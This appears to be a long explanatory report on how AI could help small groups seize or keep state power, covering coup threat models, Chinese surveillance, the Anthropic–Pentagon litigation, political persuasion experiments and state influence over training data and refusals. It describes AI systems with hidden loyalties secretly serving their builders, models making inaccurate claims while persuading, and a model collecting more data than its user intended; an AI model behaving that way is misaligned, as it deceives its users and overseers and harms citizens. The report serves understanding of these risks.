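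## Could AI let a small group take or keep control of a state?

Nobody has yet used AI to seize control of a state. There is stronger evidence that AI helps existing rulers stay in power, though most of it comes from one country.

### Why plotters have needed accomplices

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers went on a general strike and many officials ignored his orders. Kapp could not govern without their cooperation, and he gave up within a week.

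Rulers and plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, and any of those people might refuse or warn others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group could take power, even in an established democracy. The plotters might be generals, the leaders of an AI company, or a president who wants to escape the limits of the office.

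Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The first is that a government might replace its staff with AI systems loyal to a particular office-holder. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on parliament, but a machine designed to obey its commander in everything would carry it out. The second is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its official users but secretly serves someone who helped to build it. A government could install such a system without knowing this. The third is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design than anything their opponents can use.

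Protecting against one of these dangers can make another worse. Giving a president full control over the military's AI would prevent a company from interfering with it, but would also make it easier for the president to misuse it.

The argument requires AI to replace only the people whose refusal would stop a coup. Today's systems cannot do most of those people's jobs. Whether AI ever poses this danger depends on how capable it becomes and on whether governments install it without safeguards, such as audits for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues explain how AI could make a coup possible, but they do not show that one is likely.

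### Taking power and keeping it

AI that is not nearly good enough for a coup could still help a ruler who already controls the police and the courts to stay in power. Plotters have to overcome their opponents once to take power, perhaps within a few days, but a ruler has to deal with protests and ambitious colleagues for years.

Such a ruler mainly needs to depend on fewer people. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example, a dictator has $1 billion and 1,000 essential supporters. If AI cut that number to 100, he could pay each supporter five times as much and still keep half the money. Fewer people would also be in a position to remove him.

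A ruler who replaced 100,000 police officers with software might come to depend on the engineers who maintained it, at least until AI could maintain itself. Rulers would also still grow old, and a struggle over succession can bring down a government even when protests cannot.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps rulers keep power comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with local government purchases. According to ScienceBlog, the data cover 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.

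After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and those purchases reduced later unrest. Governments buy more cameras where they expect trouble, so simply comparing cities would not isolate the technology's effect. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects the likelihood of protests for reasons unrelated to policing. Weather that usually led to protests had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology.

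The contracts also led the companies that won them to develop more new products, for private customers as well as for the government. Repression normally has an economic cost. If it also helps a country's technology companies, it costs the ruler less, and those companies can then supply better tools for control.

The study does not show that facial recognition keeps governments in power. Local protests seldom threaten the Chinese leadership, and street cameras do little to stop a rival inside the party. The unrest data come from GDELT, a database built from news reports, so some of the measured decline in unrest could reflect less reporting. The systems also worked alongside a large human police force, so the study does not show whether a ruler could do without one.

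Language models could do much of the work of interpreting people's behaviour, which facial recognition leaves to humans. A security service that wanted to read 100 million messages a day would need about 208,000 people, each reading one message a minute for eight hours. At 100 tokens per message and GPT-5's 2025 price of $1.25 per million tokens, a model could read them all for $12,500 a day, plus the cost of writing its reports. The model would make mistakes, but a government that wants to frighten people may tolerate false accusations.

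This is also a concern in democracies. In a 2026 lawsuit over the military's use of its models, Anthropic argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law did not anticipate. For example, a law that lets an agency buy commercial records of people's movements threatens few people if analysts have time to study only a few hundred of them, but it would matter much more if software could study everyone. Anthropic also warned that its model, Claude, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic's claims come from one side in a legal dispute, and they describe what AI could do rather than what any agency has done.

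### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The lawsuit followed a disagreement with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The main events of 2026 were these:

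| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that every AI contract must allow any lawful use |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
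| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws |
| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks the February orders and one designation |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the government, by two votes to one |
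| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The two rulings are compatible because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had illegally punished it for public criticism. She pointed out that Hegseth had also threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, a Pentagon official was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

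The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

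Anthropic therefore remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. In October, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors to treat the exclusion as binding, although the California court had permanently blocked the other designation. The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

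### Should a company or the government set the limits?

The government's main argument is that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions, but a commander under attack could hardly wait for an answer.

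Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular operation and that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers. Her court had to decide whether the Pentagon could also punish Anthropic for refusing and for explaining its refusal in public.

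Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

In most cases an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight. A company that could switch off an army's AI would itself have a dangerous power. But the government's argument assumes that office-holders obey the law, and someone planning a coup would not. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the executive's lawyers decide what is lawful until a court rules. In this dispute the final rulings took about six months, and they conflicted. Congress, which is also elected, could write limits that bind both the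 president and the companies.

Anthropic's restrictions would have been weak protection against a president willing to break the law. They existed only in a contract, and the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. A model trained to refuse illegal orders would be harder to misuse, but the Washington court has now accepted such training as a reason to exclude a supplier. If that ruling stands, companies that sell to the military will have less reason to train their models to refuse.

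The Pentagon also worries about hidden loyalty in Anthropic's models. Its lawyers argued that the company could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". They also told Judge Lin that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like ordinary hardware, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. That is a good reason not to single out Anthropic, but the Pentagon will have the same problem with any company that replaces it.

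OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February orders. One company's refusal cannot keep a capability from the government if a competitor will supply it.

### How well do the objections hold up?

Coups are rare in mature democracies. If the main reason is that plotters cannot find enough accomplices, the historical record will become a worse guide as AI replaces those accomplices. Another reason is that a party that loses an election can expect to win a later one, so it has less to gain from a coup. This protection does not depend on how capable AI is, though it would weaken if politicians came to believe that whoever governed during the transition to advanced AI could stay in power permanently.

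Armed forces are also slow to hand decisions to machines. The US military confirmed in 2026 that it was using advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran, but said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. As long as weapons need human operators, those operators can refuse. This safeguard weakens if officers have only seconds to approve recommendations they cannot check, or if armies that wait for human approval start losing to armies that don't. War also makes courts more cautious about intervening. When the Washington court declined in April to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during an active conflict, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*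 reports.

One objection is that rivals would resist a coup, and many of them would have AI too. This objection is strong while several developers are within months of each other in capability, and it remains strong as AI improves if opponents get the improvements at about the same time. It fails if automated research gives one developer a large lead, or if every part of a government relies on the same supplier. Rivalry could also make a coup more likely, since a faction that expects its opponents to attempt one has a reason to act first.

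AI's unreliability is probably the best protection today. Suppose a plot has 20 steps and the failure of any one would expose it. If AI completes each step correctly 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the plot succeeds in 36% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 82%, and at 99.9% in 98%. Small improvements in reliability could remove much of this protection.

Plotters would still have trouble knowing how reliable their AI was, because people planning a coup in secret cannot easily ask independent experts to test it, as a government can. They would risk prison if the system failed, and they could lose power to it if it succeeded but did not share their aims.

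## How well does AI persuade people in politics?

People who want power in a democracy can avoid the risks of a coup by persuading voters instead. In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with AI changes political opinions more than a campaign advertisement or a skilled human persuader does. It is much less clear whether such conversations could change the result of an election.

### Opinions, actions and election results

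Evidence that AI changes people's opinions does not show that it changes what they do or who governs them. A voter who comes to like a candidate better may still vote for the opponent or stay at home. Even if some people do change their votes, the winner changes only if the race is close.

Researchers measure persuasion by asking people to rate a candidate or a policy, often from 0 to 100, before and after they talk with a chatbot that argues for one side. A randomly chosen control group talks about something unrelated or has no conversation. If the average rating rises from 40 to 52 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the treatment effect is the difference between the two increases, or 10 points.

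A 10-point effect on such a scale can occur whether everyone changes sides or nobody does. If everyone moved from 45 to 55, they would all cross the midpoint, but if everyone moved from 20 to 30, nobody would. Some researchers therefore measure the share of people who support a policy, which is closer to counting votes.

Actions are easier to interpret because researchers can count how many people sign a petition or give money. If 30% of the control group and 45% of the treatment group sign, the effect is 15 percentage points. Election results are the hardest to study because researchers can't rerun an election without the chatbots.

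### How far opinions move

In the largest experiments, run in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults talk with one of 19 AI models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

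A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage in the United States for interactive messages or for messages tailored to the reader. The British results agree on tailoring, since giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although many people fear this kind of targeting most.

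Small models can also be made persuasive, which limits the political advantage of owning the largest ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computation in a model's initial training adds only 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. The researchers also built a program that predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best. With its help, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. The program was itself a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so copying this method would take some resources, though far fewer than training a frontier model.

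Chatbots can also change how people feel about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The participants included 2,306 Americans (Nature Asia, 2025) and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles (Scientific American). The models, which included GPT-4o and one from DeepSeek, moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American effect was "not huge" but substantially larger than he would expect from video advertisements.

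Lin and colleagues had to compare their results with those of advertisements from earlier studies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested a campaign advertisement and chatbots in the same study. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people. Some watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge state residents. Others discussed the policy with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

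The chatbots also moved people 13.6 points against a higher minimum wage, compared with 5.9 for a video advertisement. This comparison is less reliable, because a technical fault left the video blank and Chen and colleagues had to estimate its effect from an earlier study. In November they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on another 6,157 people. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, and the effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two experiments covered seven models in total.

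An earlier study by the same team, using the older Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the advantage over advertisements may be recent. The advantage also depends on how much attention people give. Chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven exchanges, while the video advertisement lasted a minute at most. Per minute of a voter's time, the advertisement may have been more effective.

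### Facts, accurate and otherwise

The models in the British study were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Across the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values were less persuasive than models given no strategy.

Settings that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of human professionals. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect reached 15.9 points, and almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

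The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign could therefore get much of the effect with true statements, if it checked them. In a commentary on the voter experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that models can spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", as Nature Asia reports.

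Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction as the British team and found that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 less so. GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with the instruction and 20.4 without it. Without the instruction, GPT-5 more often suggested practical steps, such as calling a state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with such suggestions, but people who were already being persuaded may have prompted more of them.

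### From opinion to action

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, studied behaviour directly. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant discussed one of eight real petitions, such as one against facial recognition, with a chatbot instructed to seek their signature without revealing that aim. The chatbots used models such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

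The persuasive chatbots raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral subject. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus pay.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not tend to win the most signatures. They should have if people signed because the chatbot had changed their minds. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 0 would mean the effects were unrelated, and 1 that they rose together perfectly.

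These correlations are weak evidence on their own because they compare so few versions. With only eight, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for factual arguments are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue changed opinions nearly three times as much as other instructions did, but won no more signatures. In the second, facts were again among the best ways to change opinions but came last for signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. The best approach for signatures, which let the model choose among all the strategies, had an effect of 23.7 points.

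This is probably because different people responded. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. Someone who rates a petition 2 out of 7 might learn something new and move to 4, but she still has little reason to sign it. Someone at 6 already agrees and doesn't need more facts, but she may never have heard of the petition, or may have meant to sign one someday, and the chatbot gives her an occasion to sign. One of the more successful strategies was to have people plan exactly when and how they would act.

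Hackenburg and colleagues found that supporters' starting positions near the top of the scale did not explain why their opinions moved less than other people's. But they had not planned the comparison between supporters and others as a main test, so the difference needs confirmation.

Campaigns have long treated winning over opponents and mobilising supporters as separate jobs. If AI is good at mobilising supporters, it might affect elections by raising turnout without changing many minds. Neither experiment tested this, and voting takes more effort than filling in an online form.

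### AI against debaters and canvassers

Campaigns already employ people who persuade for a living, so AI would change less if it were only as good as they are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI and several groups of people argue for the same ten British policy positions in typed conversations. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The effects are in points on a 100-point scale:

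| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a further experiment, 43 of them first spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The median canvasser, of the 19 who took part, had held around 10,000 conversations in their career.

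AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was also almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was inaccurate.

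A final experiment tested whether people would act, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with a canvasser increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and talking with the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The model was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. Facts about what an action would achieve may therefore help to prompt it, even if facts about the wider issue do not.

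The contest suited AI in some ways. Canvassers are used to talking, but they had to type and couldn't paste in prepared answers. All the persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do better than either the AI or the canvassers.

### What changes outside an experiment

In the British experiments, researchers paid people to take part, typically about £12 an hour. Few voters would spend ten minutes arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot without being paid. In the 2025 experiments, however, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they continued for seven on average. It may therefore be harder to get people to start than to keep their attention.

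The actions were also easy. Signing a petition takes a few minutes, and giving away part of a bonus is easier than giving away money set aside for rent. These results provide little evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to join a party or spend a weekend campaigning for it.

In real politics, opponents would also try to discredit the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how well this works in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (February 2026). Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version also showed OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from that party. GPT-4.1 then tried to correct each participant's belief.

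Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). People who had read the warning wrote more and argued back rather than losing interest in the conversation.

Most of the effect remained after the warning, but a single short warning is much milder than years of partisan attacks. Experts also agreed with the model's position, which would often not be true of a campaign's chatbot. This defence also doesn't separate good information from bad, since a politician can make the same accusation against an accurate chatbot. Disclosing only that a message comes from AI may reduce persuasion less. The AI in the voter experiments still persuaded participants who knew that it would try to.

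### Reach, time and opponents

Ben Tappin, who worked on all three of the British studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (December 2025) that researchers pay too much attention to the effect per person. The number of people who see a message matters too, and it varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one. A simple formula combines the two:

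votes moved = N × r × e

The number of votes a campaign changes is N × r × e, where N is the number of voters, r is the share of them that the campaign reaches, and e is the share of those people who change their vote as a result. In an electorate of one million, a chatbot that talks with 1% of voters and has an effect of 10 percentage points changes 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1,000 votes. An advertisement with an effect of 0.2 points is one-fiftieth as persuasive, but if it reaches half the electorate, 50 times as many people as the chatbot, it also changes 1,000,000 × 0.50 × 0.002 = 1,000 votes.

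If all 1,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 2,000 votes, or 0.2% of the electorate. That would decide only a very close race. The 10-point effect is also a generous assumption, because it means that one person in ten changes their vote, while most of the experiments measured movement on a scale or support for a single policy.

Effects also fade. If 40% remained after a month, as in the 2025 British experiments, a chatbot campaign that ended a month before the election would move 400 votes instead of 1,000. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the experiments that included debaters and canvassers. After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. If the same share of the campaign's effect remained on election day, it would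 move about 150 votes.

The effect of advertisements also fades. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week. But a campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people the evening before an election, whereas a chatbot needs several minutes from each voter. Repeated conversations with a chatbot might sustain or strengthen its effect, but none of these experiments tested this.

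An opposing campaign can cancel much of the gain. In the following examples, both campaigns use chatbots just before the election, in the same electorate of one million:

| Campaign A | Campaign B | Net votes moved to A |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 1%, 10-point effect | Does nothing | 1,000 |
| Reaches 1%, 10-point effect | Reaches 1%, 10-point effect | 0 |
| Reaches 1%, 15-point effect | Reaches 1%, 10-point effect | 500 |
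| Reaches 10%, 10-point effect | Reaches 1%, 15-point effect | 8,500 |

Suppose two campaigns use AI models to persuade voters, and one model raises support by 15 points among the people it reaches while the other raises it by 10. That difference is about as large, in proportion, as the one Chen and colleagues found between their most and least persuasive models in November 2025. If each campaign reaches 10,000 people and campaign A has the better model, it gains a net 500 votes. If campaign A has the worse model but reaches 100,000 people, it gains a net 8,500.

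Political messages can also reach many people without measurably influencing them. Removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 American election had no detectable effect on their knowledge, views or behaviour, according to *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a set of research notes. But because both sides' advertisements were removed, this result does not show what would happen if only one side could advertise. Small effects are also very hard to detect, since researchers would need about a million people in each group to find a 0.2-point effect reliably in a simple two-group comparison.

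*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint on AI and online information, predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. This gives strong reason to doubt that a campaign could get millions of voters to talk with its own chatbot. But hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. The doubt applies less to the companies behind these chatbots because they would not have to find an audience. Controlling such a channel could matter more than having the most persuasive model.

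## Who controls what people learn through AI systems?

Whoever shapes a chatbot's answers can influence what its users believe without running a campaign. The companies behind the chatbots have the most direct control. Governments also influence the answers, even from models they neither own nor regulate.

### Where an answer can change

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which country Crimea belongs to. The reply depends on decisions at several points:

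| Point | What can change there | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts the model learns from | Developers, and the publishers and governments that put text online or withhold it |
| Later training | Which kinds of answer the model learns to prefer | Developers |
| Standing instructions | Tone, topics and rules for every conversation | The company running the chatbot |
| Search | Which pages the model reads before answering | The search provider, and publishers that allow access |
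| Refusals | Which requests get no answer | Developers, sometimes under government orders |
| Feed or device | Which posts or assistant people see first | Owners of social networks and makers of phones |

Standing instructions, or the system prompt, are text that the company adds to every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Small changes to them can have large effects. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open-weight models how likely they would be to endorse tweets that used techniques such as name-calling and appeals to fear. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.4 when a single phrase in the instructions described a left-leaning user and 3.4 when it described a right-leaning one. The models were playing a role, so the result is weak evidence of how they usually answer.

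A company can reverse a change to a model's instructions within minutes. It is harder to remove what the model learned in training, and every copy of an open-weight model carries it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restriction in a provider's software affects only that provider's service, while a restriction in the model's parameters applies wherever the model runs.

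### State media in training data

Developers train models on text from the open web, and governments publish much of that text for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how such text affects models, mainly in China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripts to print. The researchers collected about 530,000 scripted articles and 199,000 articles from an official news app, then searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models.

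About 3.1 million (1.64%) of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove the material just by blocking those sites.

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested what the developers' models had memorised. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

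To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, on more of it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. The original model had learned from relatively little Chinese text, so it may have been easier to shift than a commercial model.

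Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that had nothing to do with China. Other models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed the same pattern, including on questions that real users had asked.

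The effect also appears in other languages. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably the models tended to answer about its government in its own language compared with English. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. Every current model he tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

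These tests count how often one answer was more favourable than another, not by how much. People who write in Chinese might also be more positive about China for reasons unrelated to state media. The Llama experiment makes it likely that state media account for part of the difference, but nobody outside the companies can say how large a part.

### Who leaves the web and who stays

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media supplied only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in a large English training collection. In 2013, 39% of the state media pages came from outlets under a government's editorial control, and the rest came from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. By 2025, the government-controlled share had risen to 93%.

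Much of the recent increase probably happened because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages. Blocking may protect a publisher's income, but it leaves more of the training data to governments that are willing to give their news away. The figures depend on how researchers classify each outlet. Li and colleagues applied their 2025 classification to every year, and with the 2022 classification the share rises from 33% to 82%.

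State media supply a much larger share of the pages in languages with little text online. In a similar multilingual collection, they supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. More than half of the Uyghur state media pages come from controlled outlets.

Developers can filter state propaganda out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda. They argued that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics, so Russian web pages do not reflect what Russians freely think. Filtering may make a model more accurate, but it also lets the developer decide which government's claims count as propaganda.

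The same problem arises when a chatbot searches for sources before it answers. Li and colleagues asked four models who owned each of 251 disputed territories. Letting the models read state media made their answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and more in 2. Reading Wikipedia improved agreement in 7 of 8 settings, as expected, since the answers were compared with Wikipedia. When a model read media from every country that claimed a territory, its answers varied less between languages than when it read media from only one side. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and current ones may judge their sources better.

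### What Chinese models refuse

Chinese rules require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just less capable overall.

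Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by asking ten models for help with political activities and changing one detail of the request at a time. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or invented country. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even if the aim was a peaceful rally in support of the government.

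Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could lead to street protests. The models were less selective, and refused some requests for criticism unrelated to organising protests. Liu and colleagues also found that the strictest models were not the hardest to bypass by rewording a request.

When a model avoids criticizing a government, its refusals can look like a safety measure. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models assist propaganda campaigns, checked for this with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Ten of 19 models complied with requests about these claims nearly as often as with requests about harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests about the claims critical of China (83%) than with those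 about harmless claims (70%). The models from the two Chinese developers had seemed cautious about propaganda partly because they avoided criticism of China.

American models may also follow foreign censorship rules where they don't apply. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, sent identical prompts from Australia to ten commercial models, asking about countries with strict and permissive speech laws. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes behaved as though authoritarian countries' restrictions applied to users elsewhere. The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy".

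### Intent, error and disputed neutrality

It is often hard to tell whether a slanted answer is deliberate. In China the intent is clear because the government publishes its rules. It is less clear in the best-known American cases.

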